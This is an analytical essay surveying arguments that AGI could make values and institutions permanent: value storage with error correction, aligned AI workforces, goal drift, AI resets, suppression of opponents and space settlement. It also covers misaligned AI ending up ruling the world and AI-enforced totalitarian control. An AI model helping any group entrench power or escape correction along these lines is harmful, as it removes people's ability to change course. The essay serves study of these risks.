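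1. People could store detailed values for an extremely long time without losing any information.
2. They could build AI systems that pursue those values.
3. The systems could keep learning without their goals changing.
4. An institution run by such systems could survive disasters and opponents, if it once dominated the world.

Finnveden and colleagues have in mind AI that is roughly as capable as a human, and they think lasting institutions would not require superintelligence. They do not say that such institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. They ask what people with ample resources could reasonably develop if they wanted stability, so a delay of several decades would not refute their claim.

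### Why past regimes fell

History gives reason to doubt that values and institutions can be preserved for long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of such failures and argue that each might stop operating.

One source of instability is foreign intervention. The Reich lost a war, and the Aztecs fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies, but foreigners can also destabilise a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, which gave its government a reason to rearm. A world government would face no foreign threats. Finnveden and colleagues think the lack of a world government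 so far is weak evidence about the future, because the technology to run one has not existed for long.

Values and institutions also change because leaders age and die. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after he died. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine might one day prevent ageing, and AI systems need not age at all. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which implies that most lose power in other ways.

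New technology can favour new values. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when civilisation has invented every major technology. They might stop mattering before then, since Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that a new technology would let a powerless group overcome one that already has as many loyal AI systems as it wants. They also expect that AI systems would not need particular beliefs to do particular jobs. A king's subjects may obey only if they believe that God chose him, but an AI system could simply have the goal of serving him.

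New technology could still force some regimes to choose between their aims. Suppose a regime wants to keep power, do what its people want and leave their beliefs alone. If a new invention leads the people to want a different government, the regime has to give up one of these aims.

The remaining cause is rebellion. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police take part or stand aside. A regime whose forces were AI systems that shared its goals would not face this danger. Rebels could defeat loyal forces only if the regime were not much stronger than they were.

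Finnveden and colleagues use the list, which they don't claim is complete, to show that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. This is a modest conclusion, because exit rates from different causes roughly add. If each of four causes gave a regime a 10% chance of falling per century, removing three of them would still leave it lasting only ten centuries on average. To last a million years on average, it would need a total exit rate of about 0.01% per century, including any causes that nobody has thought of.

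### Storing detailed values

Founders of institutions have long been able to leave written rules, but these contain little detail. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing values in minds that can answer new questions.

An institution could keep whole-brain emulations of its founders, which are computer models of their brains detailed enough to think as they do, and consult them whenever a dilemma arose. Without this technology, it could use an AI system that had discussed the founders' values with them at length, including many borderline cases. Such a system might preserve a commitment to democracy, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion or a rule of always doing what some group of people would have wanted. The method would not work for every set of values, because some people value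 not having anything locked in.

A stored mind is a file, and files can become corrupted. Cosmic rays, for example, sometimes change a bit (a single 0 or 1) in a computer's memory. Digital error correction protects against this by storing extra information. In the simplest version, the computer keeps several copies of every bit, compares them regularly and resets any copy that differs from the majority. A bit is lost only if most of its copies change between two checks.

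With any number of copies, errors eventually become likely. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper, Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to have a 99% chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden replied with a calculation that assumed each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of changing on any given day and that the computer checks its copies daily. With one copy, a particular bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving the billion years. With three copies, its chance of being corrupted falls to about 2 in 10 billion, but a million or more of the petabyte's bits would still be wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

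Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by doing each part of the work on several machines and using the most common answer. This is practical even for enormous calculations, because squaring the number of steps only doubles the number of machines needed for each part.

These methods assume that errors are independent. That is reasonable for cosmic rays but not for an earthquake, which could destroy every copy in a building at once. The institution would therefore also need copies in different places.

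Suppose the institution keeps five copies in distant places. Each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, independently of the others, and the institution replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. The chance of this happening within a million years is about one in 10,000. Each extra copy makes the expected time until all are lost a hundred times longer.

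Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that would destroy every copy at once.

| Copies | Expected time until all are lost, if independent | Chance of losing all within a million years, if independent | The same chance with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 2 | 10,000 years | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
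| 3 | 1 million years | 63% | 86% |
| 4 | 100 million years | 1% | 64% |
| 5 | 10 billion years | 0.01% | 63% |

With the shared danger, even a thousand copies would leave a 63% chance of losing everything. The calculation for five copies gives such a small number only because it assumes that nothing can destroy them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. A hidden fault in the copying software might also do so if the institution had already installed that software everywhere.

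Storage also requires maintenance. Finnveden's calculation assumes a functioning civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old machines, because a hard drive left alone for a billion years would wear out no matter how well its data was encoded. The claim that values can last therefore depends partly on the claim that the institution maintaining the storage can last too.

Finnveden estimated that an institution would need storage 25 times the size of its data to protect that data against small errors and local accidents. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that did this would lose out to rivals that used the space for something else, or whether even one without rivals might accept some change in its values in return for ten times more usable storage. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much protection.

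In the blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson objects that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots", meaning that a program stops working properly because the systems around it have changed, even if the program itself hasn't. Error correction can't prevent that. It can preserve a founder's mind perfectly, but the mind would still have to understand and act in a world that the founder never saw.

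### Giving AI systems the intended goals

An institution needs workers as well as stored values. Human workers have goals of their own, such as survival and status, that can conflict with the institution's. Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems doing all the work the institution needs to survive. They call such a system aligned if it pursues the institution's goal competently and fails only by accident.

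Storing copies protects much better against accidents than against sabotage, because a disloyal engineer might try to destroy all the copies at once. Finnveden and colleagues think that very few accidents could destroy a whole institution of this kind. Their example of one that could is fundamental physics research triggering the collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy everything in its path.

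The alignment problem is the task of giving AI systems the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had solved it, and it remains unsolved in late 2026. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their most capable systems will stay within the limits set for them.

Finnveden and colleagues think the alignment problem is likely to be solved given enough time and investment. Designers might make AI systems more single-minded than any human, test them in many simulated situations and perhaps read their thoughts. Lock-in would also require solving only a relatively easy version of the problem. The systems need not be much more capable than humans, and a dominant institution could ban competing unaligned systems, so designers could use very slow and expensive methods to make their own systems safe.

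The systems' values would not have to match the founders' perfectly either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each human generation passes on 99% of its predecessors' values. After 100 generations, only 37% of the founders' values would remain. An AI system that started with 90% of them and never had to hand over to a successor would preserve them better, as long as the missing 10% was not vital.

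The argument that the systems need not be competitive applies only to a group that already dominates the world, because only such a group can use slow and expensive methods. But Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to keep control by producing huge numbers of loyal AI systems. A group that hoped to gain its dominance through AI would have to align its systems while still racing its rivals. This problem would be easier to avoid if most of the world's military and economic powers set up the institution together, which is the case described in Finnveden and colleagues' main claim.

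The philosopher Michael Plant raised a different objection in the forum discussion. People who worry about AI often say that nobody will manage to align it, whereas people who worry about lock-in seem to assume that somebody will. Finnveden answered that the two positions are compatible. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, who thinks that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky worries that they won't have that textbook and will have to succeed on the first serious attempt. According to a reply in another copy of the discussion, alignment in a realistic scenario with limited time "still seems like a hard problem".

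If people build AGI without solving the alignment problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, though they don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after that. So even if alignment isn't solved, the world may not go on changing unpredictably under human control. But nobody would have chosen the resulting values, so this outcome would not show that people can make their chosen values last.

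### Keeping goals from drifting

Error correction keeps a computer's stored data accurate and its programs running correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from running a program correctly. A program that learns is supposed to change, and an AI system that governs people would have to keep learning facts and adjusting its rules of thumb.

If an AI system's goals were completely separate from the rest of its thinking, learning would not affect them. An institution could then preserve them by protecting a single file, as Finnveden told a commenter in the forum discussion. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences sometimes change them. AI systems may be similar.

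Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. Suppose an AI system's goal is to protect a country's citizens. If people later become able to copy their minds onto computers, the system will have to decide whether a copy of a citizen is a citizen and whether ten copies count as ten citizens, which the founders may never have considered.

Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons why AI goals might drift less than human ones. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Evolution gave people goals that usually help with reproduction, rather than the explicit goal of reproducing, and which of these goals help most depends on age and circumstances. If developers could train an AI system to aim directly at the intended goal, there would be no obvious reason for training to favour systems whose goals change. To do this, developers would need to understand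 how training forms goals.

Because individual systems might drift anyway, Finnveden and colleagues consider how an institution could keep its goals even if some of its members changed theirs. It could reset its systems often to an earlier, trusted version. It could also give important decisions to several copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority, or have trusted systems supervise and test those that had learned a lot.

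A simple model shows why resetting could help so much. Suppose a system's values move one step each year, at random, either towards or away from some rival view, and the institution fails if they ever get 100 steps from where they started. Without resets, failure takes 10,000 years on average. If the institution resets the system every ten years, the original values behave like an attractor, and the system can never get more than ten steps away from them.

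It doesn't help against a single large change, such as an argument that persuades a system to abandon its goal. Majority voting has a similar weakness. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. But copies of the same mind probably have the same blind spots, and if one bad argument can fool all of them, voting provides no protection.

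Wei Dai made this objection in the forum discussion. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument for a new way of producing pleasure with half the resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in how every mind there reasons, and the method actually produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation then no longer promotes its original value, even though nobody has rejected it.

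Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that cared about being right would probably succeed, because it is hard to stay wrong forever if many open-minded people have unlimited time to find the mistake. He was more pessimistic about civilisations that were strongly attached to their current views.

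Even deciding whether a system's values have drifted can be difficult. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several signs. The system's judgements might plainly contradict what the founders said. An earlier version of the system, given an accurate summary of the later version's aims, might be sure that the later version has broken a rule. Or the conclusions might depend on the order in which the system received the arguments. But even an accurate summary can make good decisions sound terrible. Someone from 1700 who heard only that future doctors would stop people's hearts and cut open their chests might conclude that medicine had become evil.

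#### The price of banning philosophy

An institution that feared such changes could avoid the arguments that cause them. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme version in which it prevents all reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. Values that reflection would show to be incoherent could then last because nobody was allowed to reflect on them.

Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably blocked all reasoning of this kind. Finnveden answered that the institution could do it by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few developing technology, and none doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this approach seemed like a bad idea.

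It might also be hard to ban philosophy alone because, as Dai pointed out, new technologies often raise philosophical questions, such as how to use them safely. An institution might therefore have to stop developing technology as well, and Finnveden and colleagues consider one that halts all social and technological change. Such an institution would face few dilemmas that its founders had not considered. But if it stopped developing technology too early, it might never be able to leave the Earth, and would then end when the planet became uninhabitable.

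For this reason, Dai thought it more useful to ask how much of the universe's potential value lock-in would waste than whether it was feasible. If the only way to achieve it wasted 99%, that would be the most important fact about it. A large waste of value would probably make fewer groups choose lock-in, but those that did would cause enormous and lasting harm. It would also affect which groups chose it, because people who expected to learn from further reflection would see a ban on philosophy as a serious loss, while people who were certain of their values would think they were giving up nothing.

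Finnveden and colleagues also admit that all institutions willing to keep thinking about philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way. In that case, only institutions that refused to keep thinking about it could preserve different values.

Resetting and testing AI systems could also be seriously wrong morally. If the systems have experiences that matter morally, returning them to earlier versions might harm them, as it would harm a person. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be possible to design minds that these methods would not harm. They discuss the methods despite the possible harm because they want to know what unscrupulous people could do.

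They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. This gap matters more over longer periods. If an institution's goals had a one-in-a-million chance of changing each year, they would seem perfectly stable to any human observer, yet they would last only a million years on average. To last a trillion years on average, they would need a rate of change a million times lower, which nobody could measure in advance.

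### Surviving disasters and opponents

The last premise concerns threats from outside. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that has uncontested military and economic superiority over the whole world and wants to keep it. They argue that it probably could.

Local disasters would not threaten the institution, because it could keep copies in many places of everything it needed to rebuild. Global natural disasters are rare, and they threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. AI systems don't need crops, so an institution with other sources of energy could easily survive. It would have to move into space before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

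Human opponents would be weak from the start. The institution could produce enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber all the people and disloyal AI systems that might oppose it, so it could watch them as closely as necessary. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution might only need to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle unoccupied parts of space.

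Some institutions would need more control than this, depending on how they prevent their goals from drifting. If an institution's AI systems kept their goals only as long as they never encountered certain arguments, it would have to stop other people from discovering and spreading those arguments. If it used a less capable kind of AI because that kind had more stable goals, it would have to stop anyone from developing a more capable kind.

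A cyberattack might succeed where an ordinary rebellion would fail, because a group with few resources might find a weakness that every copy of the institution's software shares. Having vastly more AI systems than the attackers would not help the institution much if a single attack could disable or capture them all. This is the situation in the last column of the table, where adding copies hardly reduces the risk.

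Finnveden and colleagues allow two exceptions to their claim: usable resources will eventually run out, and the institution could meet an alien civilisation, which might already be as powerful as it is. They estimate that we won't see one for billions of years, even if aliens are fairly common. Hanson, who expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years, concludes that no power on Earth could make its values last forever. But a billion years of influence is more than enough for the longtermist argument. If territory in space is easy to defend, the institution might even keep what it had after meeting aliens. Cosmologists also predict that in about 150 billion years the universe will have expanded so much that only a few dozen nearby galaxies will be within reach. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet outsiders again.

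### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues consider their premises about storing information and preventing disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that people could build a civilisation that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. To last billions or trillions of years, it would have to develop space travel and might meet aliens. It might also encounter physical events that nobody expects, since scientists have studied a universe 13 billion years old for only a few centuries.

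Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They suggest at least 20% as a fairly robust estimate of the probability that this is possible. If the four premises were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 84% for a 50% chance that all four are true, and about 67% for a 20% chance.

These are probabilities that such a society is possible. If that probability is 20%, and there is then a 10% chance that some group will both gain dominance and use it this way, the chance of this kind of lock-in is only 2%.

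Finnveden and colleagues briefly discuss why people might choose stability. AI could make societies so rich that they would hardly notice the cost. Rivals who don't trust each other could also jointly design AI systems committed to a compromise between their aims and give those systems the military power to enforce it, so that neither side had to rely on the other's future leaders. The three authors think that getting different groups to agree would be a much bigger obstacle than the expense.

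People might also want stability for selfish reasons. AI systems could think much faster than humans, which might speed up technological progress and the social changes that lead to wars. If a century of upheaval could happen in a year, leaders who hoped to stay safe for 30 years would need a government that could survive 3,000 years of change at today's pace. Once they had built one, making it last much longer might take little extra effort, though Finnveden and colleagues note that each further extension could also become harder.

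### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth report supports it, only some informal notes by Riedel.

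*AGI and Lock-in* appeared the next year and drew partly on an unfinished report by Riedel, so it addresses much of the complaint that nobody had worked out the details. Karnofsky's more serious doubt is about competition between societies. His reasons why past rulers couldn't keep things as they were overlap with the causes above, and he thinks technology could remove most of them. He adds that governments have had limited ability to monitor and control their own countries, and that most of today's governments want to improve people's lives rather than keep everything the same. Technology could give governments more control and leave them less to improve.

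Competition is different, because a government with complete control over its own society could still be attacked by others that also have advanced technology. The four-premise argument largely avoids this problem by starting with an institution that already dominates the world. Karnofsky thinks such an institution might emerge, because a country that developed AI able to automate science a few months before anyone else could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. But competition might also continue indefinitely.

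In the forum discussion, a reply to a similar objection accepts that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. It still gives a dominant institution a "non-trivial probability", and adds that rivals might set up a stable compromise or become individually stable if defence were much easier than attack. The reply bases this largely on the fact that these outcomes sound plausible and that nobody has offered great arguments for being confident in an alternative. That is a reason not to dismiss lock-in, but it gives little basis for estimating its probability.

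Karnofsky considers three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. Competition might continue but have predictable results, such as the most ambitious and aggressive beings filling the galaxy. Or the world might remain free and unpredictable. He argues that if this century decides which of these happens, it could be the most important century of all time, even if the world stays unpredictable.

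He also thinks most of his case would hold even if lock-in were impossible. This century might still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world run by digital minds or other beings very unlike us. That would make the century important for humanity, but the expected effects of how humans handled the transition could become negligible if billions of years of unpredictable change followed.

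The unpredictable future would be an exception only if it were hard to leave. Karnofsky suggests that people might have to preserve it deliberately, with measures that stop governments from locking things in and stop competition from deciding the outcome. Those measures would have to last as long as the freedom they protected, so they would face many of the same threats as any other permanent institution.

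## Long life, concentrated power and space settlement as other routes to permanence

Besides AI systems that enforce a constitution, MacAskill's Forethought essay describes several other ways he thinks values could come to last. Each would remove a past cause of change, such as rulers dying, children disagreeing with their parents, people changing their minds, inventions upsetting governments, or rivals conquering them.

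A regime that escapes one source of change still faces all the rest, because exit rates from different causes add up. Most of these mechanisms would therefore have to work together, so a long list of them doesn't make permanence as likely as it would if any one were enough. MacAskill also expects most of them to follow from the same event, the rapid technological progress that AGI might set off, so their chances of success aren't independent.

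### Long lives and copied minds

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that if medicine could have kept them in peak condition, they would probably still be in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Long life would also give selfish rulers a reason to plan for the distant future, because they would be there to enjoy it.

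Sandberg found that the average dictator would gain only four years from not ageing, but long life could still make the most secure tyrannies much more durable. Most dictators fall to coups, revolts or wars, so ageing hardly matters to them. For the few who have crushed all opposition, ageing is the main remaining threat.

A long life would not fix a ruler's mind, since someone who lives for 10,000 years has 10,000 years in which to reconsider. Copies of a ruler would also drift apart. A Stalin who commands an army has different interests from a Stalin who reports to him, and a group of Stalins seem unlikely to trust one another. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of the essay, suggested that several undying powers with conflicting values might go on competing, in which case the future would be no more settled than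 the evolution of life on Earth.

### Designing successors

People who choose to die could still pass on their values if they could choose what their successors want. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AI systems, whose makers decide their preferences, and that parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would be more likely to support their ruler sincerely than to hate the regime secretly. Someone would have designed them to be loyal, so the regime would not need to watch them.

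Caplan describes how a regime could use genetic tests to keep people predisposed to critical thinking out of the ruling party, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. He thinks the danger to past totalitarian regimes came from hidden sceptics near the top. A reliable way to exclude such sceptics from the leadership could therefore help a regime last much longer, while better surveillance of ordinary people would make little difference.

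Values could also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas usually win because their opponents die, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, a well-meaning generation that gave its children its moral views could end moral progress by accident.

Disagreement among the designers would work against this. Caplan thinks that parents who were free to choose their children's traits would choose very different ones, so he mainly fears governments using the technology. Copying would also have to be extremely accurate. Even if each 30-year generation passed on 99.99% of its values, less than 4% would remain after a million years. Designers could copy every generation from one stored original, but that brings back the problems of storing and interpreting values.

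### Convictions that nobody can shake

Today people can change their own beliefs only clumsily, for instance by choosing their friends or what they read. A mind that runs on a computer could edit itself directly, and MacAskill thinks brain science might eventually let biological people do something similar. A religious zealot could choose to be so certain of a doctrine that no evidence would change their mind. A party member might make their loyalty irrevocable to prove it to others. Ordinary people might face pressure to give themselves an unshakeable horror of the views their community most condemns.

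Some changes in a person's desires would last because the person would not want to reverse them. For example, someone who comes to want to obey a certain teacher, and also wants to keep that desire, has no motive to give up either. Small early choices could therefore determine what someone believes much later, even if they never meant to make their beliefs permanent.

Making one's own beliefs unshakeable affects the far future only if the people who do it keep power for a very long time, and the beliefs themselves could make that harder. A ruler who is certain that God will protect the capital has no reason to defend it. Fixing only one's values and leaving factual beliefs open would avoid this problem, but it isn't always clear whether a belief is a value or a factual claim. An enemy who captured these people could also use the technology to reverse the change.

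### The end of invention

Like Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill expects technological maturity to end the upheavals that new inventions cause. He adds that invention would slow before then, as the remaining discoveries became fewer and harder. Advanced technology would also let governments foresee and manage floods and epidemics, and AI advisers could help leaders avoid mistakes.

Dictators' mistakes have mattered a great deal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan attributes such errors partly to fear, since people in totalitarian states do not like to report bad news. AI advisers that did not fear the ruler would make these errors less likely, unless the ruler had designed them to agree with him.

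The weakness of this mechanism is timing. If discovery continues at a modest pace for a million years, a regime has to survive everything discovered in that time. On MacAskill's own account, it would also have to survive a burst of invention faster than any in history before the slowdown began.

### A world with no rivals

Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world government could last starts from a dilemma. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders remains committed to it. Contact with richer and freer countries weakens that commitment, as it did among Soviet officials. A regime can cut itself off, like North Korea or communist Albania, but it then learns nothing from abroad and falls behind. In the long run its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

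A totalitarian state that covered the whole world would escape the dilemma, because it would have no neighbours to compare itself with or fall behind. It could let its economy and science stagnate, which might make it safer, since a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could be almost as stable. The danger would be a breakaway country that became free and made the others look bad.

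Caplan does not think poor performance would bring such a government down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of their own people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

He estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

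| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that the figures involve guesswork, and they don't quite fit his claim that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If a single world government would carry a 25% risk, the overall risk can be 5% only if the chance of such a government is at most 20%. Even a 60% chance would make the overall risk at least 15%. The conditional figures are more useful, because they imply that nearly all the danger comes from political unification.

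*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a highly simplified calculation that puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. This is far from an estimate of permanence, because a regime that lasted a thousand years would be the longest tyranny in history but would occupy only a millionth of the Earth's remaining billion habitable years.

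Caplan and MacAskill also disagree about how a world government would arise. Caplan expects countries to merge gradually and democratically, and the resulting government to decay into tyranny later. He doubts that one country could conquer the world with a breakthrough in AI, because modern communications would let others copy it too quickly. MacAskill expects AI progress to accelerate so sharply that even a small lead could become decisive. Robin Hanson, who shares Caplan's doubt, argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that such a sudden takeover was the only scenario MacAskill had offered that could plausibly make values permanent. The later essay offers alternatives, such as AI-enforced treaties between several powers.

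MacAskill adds a reason to think that a world dictatorship would be unusually bad as well as long, which is that people who seek and win absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. This matters because the four conditions require a foreseeable difference in value between the states, and it is much less clear whether most of the other mechanisms would have good or bad effects.

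Caplan worries that fear of other disasters could bring about such a government. He repeated this warning, and the 5% figure, in a post for Econlib (2008), though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The warning applies to anyone who hopes to secure human survival by putting one authority in charge of dangerous technology.

### Holding territory in space

Conquest would also stop changing borders if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders a large advantage until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill thinks that the advantage could become permanent between star systems. Whoever first settled a system could then keep it, so the original division of the stars would shape everything afterwards. Giving systems to whoever reached them first would favour the most powerful groups of that time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. Even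 an allocation carefully designed to be fair might rest on a mistaken principle, and later sales and gifts would only partly correct the mistake.

Unlike most other routes to permanence, space settlement doesn't require anyone to want permanence, since settlers would keep their territory by default. It could also begin early. MacAskill estimates that sending small, extremely fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each could carry an AI system and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

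Nobody has fought a war between stars, so the argument that defence would win rests on physics. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, works through an imaginary war in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Two equally advanced civilisations each command the energy of a whole galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart. Rob Wiblin explains the result in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours:

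- **Lasers** arrive without warning, but the attacker aims using light that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.
- **Missiles** at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but the defender could see the launch more than 250,000 years before they arrived. A small sideways push would make them miss.
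- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down, which makes them visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy that has all its industry nearby.

Conquest would therefore use up more resources than it gained. Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, allows exceptions for attackers who hate the other side more than they value their own resources, and for young civilisations that have not yet prepared.

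This analysis supports permanent borders between galaxies much better than the borders between neighbouring stars that MacAskill's example needs. If the stars were four light years apart, the same missile would give the defender about five months of warning. A laser beam would arrive eight years after the light used to aim it had left the target, so the target would have far less time to move away than if it were in another galaxy. Defenders would still have their industry nearby, and perhaps that is enough. But settlers would be in much more danger from other groups in their own galaxy than from aliens in Andromeda.

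The ability to hold territory also does not protect anyone from weapons that only destroy. Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that many independent settlements would make a galaxy-wide disaster almost certain in time. One settlement might release self-replicating machines that hunt down life everywhere. Another might trigger vacuum decay, which Finnveden and colleagues also mention and which would spread at the speed of light. If a million settlements each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the combined risk would be 0.1% per century, and the civilisation would last only about 100,000 years on average.

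Stone's conclusion depends on at least one danger that nobody can stop and a risk that does not fall towards zero. His best guess is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is physically possible, and Wiblin thinks a well-prepared galaxy could detect and destroy hostile replicators. If Stone is right, however, a patchwork of secure, independent settlements would not be an end state. The only lasting outcomes would be ruin or a system of government that reached every settlement, and Stone suggests that people may need to set up such a system before they leave for other stars.

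### Lock-in escape velocity

A group that takes power without the means to rule permanently could still acquire them later. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use the ten years to secure another 20, the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks people today can probably already reach this point. The scope of the lock-in could also grow. A group might start by keeping power and fix particular laws later, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral rules that gradually lead to more.

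MacAskill gives no figures for the risk of losing power, so the ones here are assumptions. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first term and halves with each new term. The chance of surviving the first three terms is 80% × 90% × 95%, or 68%. All the later terms together lower this by only about three points, leaving a 65% chance of ruling for ever. If the risk instead stays at 20% in every term, the regime is certain to fall eventually. The table compares these cases with two others, using his terms of 10, 20 and 40 years, each twice as long as the last.

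| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 10 terms (10,230 years) | After 27 terms (1.3 billion years) | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, then halves each term | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 20%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on | 54% | 44% | 0 |
| 20% in every term | 11% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Halves each term, plus a constant danger of 1 in 10,000 a year | 23% | Practically none | 0 |

The third row is less reassuring than "certain to fall" suggests. Because each term is twice as long as the last, a 20% risk per term means that the yearly risk halves with each term. The regime will probably fall within a century or so, but its average time in power over those 1.3 billion years is more than four million years, mostly because it survives all 27 terms in roughly one case in 400. If terms stayed at ten years, the average would be only about four decades. An expected-value argument can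 therefore give great weight to a regime that isn't permanent, but it then depends on small probabilities.

In the first row, the regime's total risk of losing power during the tenth term, which lasts 5,120 years, is 0.04%, or about one in 13 million per year. No government has come close to being that secure. A constant danger, such as a hidden fault in all the regime's AI systems, also adds more risk as the terms lengthen. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the regime each year, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk in the first term and 40 in the tenth. The argument depends on whether leaders can quickly reduce every kind of risk, including those they haven't thought of, and calling this process "bootstrapping" does little to show that it would succeed.

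MacAskill's claim that some people would try to lock in their power is more convincing. Whatever someone values, holding power helps to protect it, and giving up the chance could look reckless to anyone who fears that fascists or communists will take over later. During a burst of invention, governments would also have good reasons to build surveillance systems, for example to stop people from making biological weapons, and could later use them to keep power.

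His historical examples show that attempts are common but have had mixed results. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases suggest that it is easier to wipe out a rival's beliefs permanently than to make one's own last. Even so, permanently destroying a set of values is a kind of lasting influence if nobody would have arrived at them again.

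### A third of the variance

Overall, MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average.

Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and each now looks equally likely. The variance would fall by a third if, for example, a well-informed observer in 2100 put the chance of an excellent future at either 79% or 21%. This would make the century extremely important but still leave a lot uncertain. On MacAskill's view, extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of the fall, and so for less than a sixth of the present variance.

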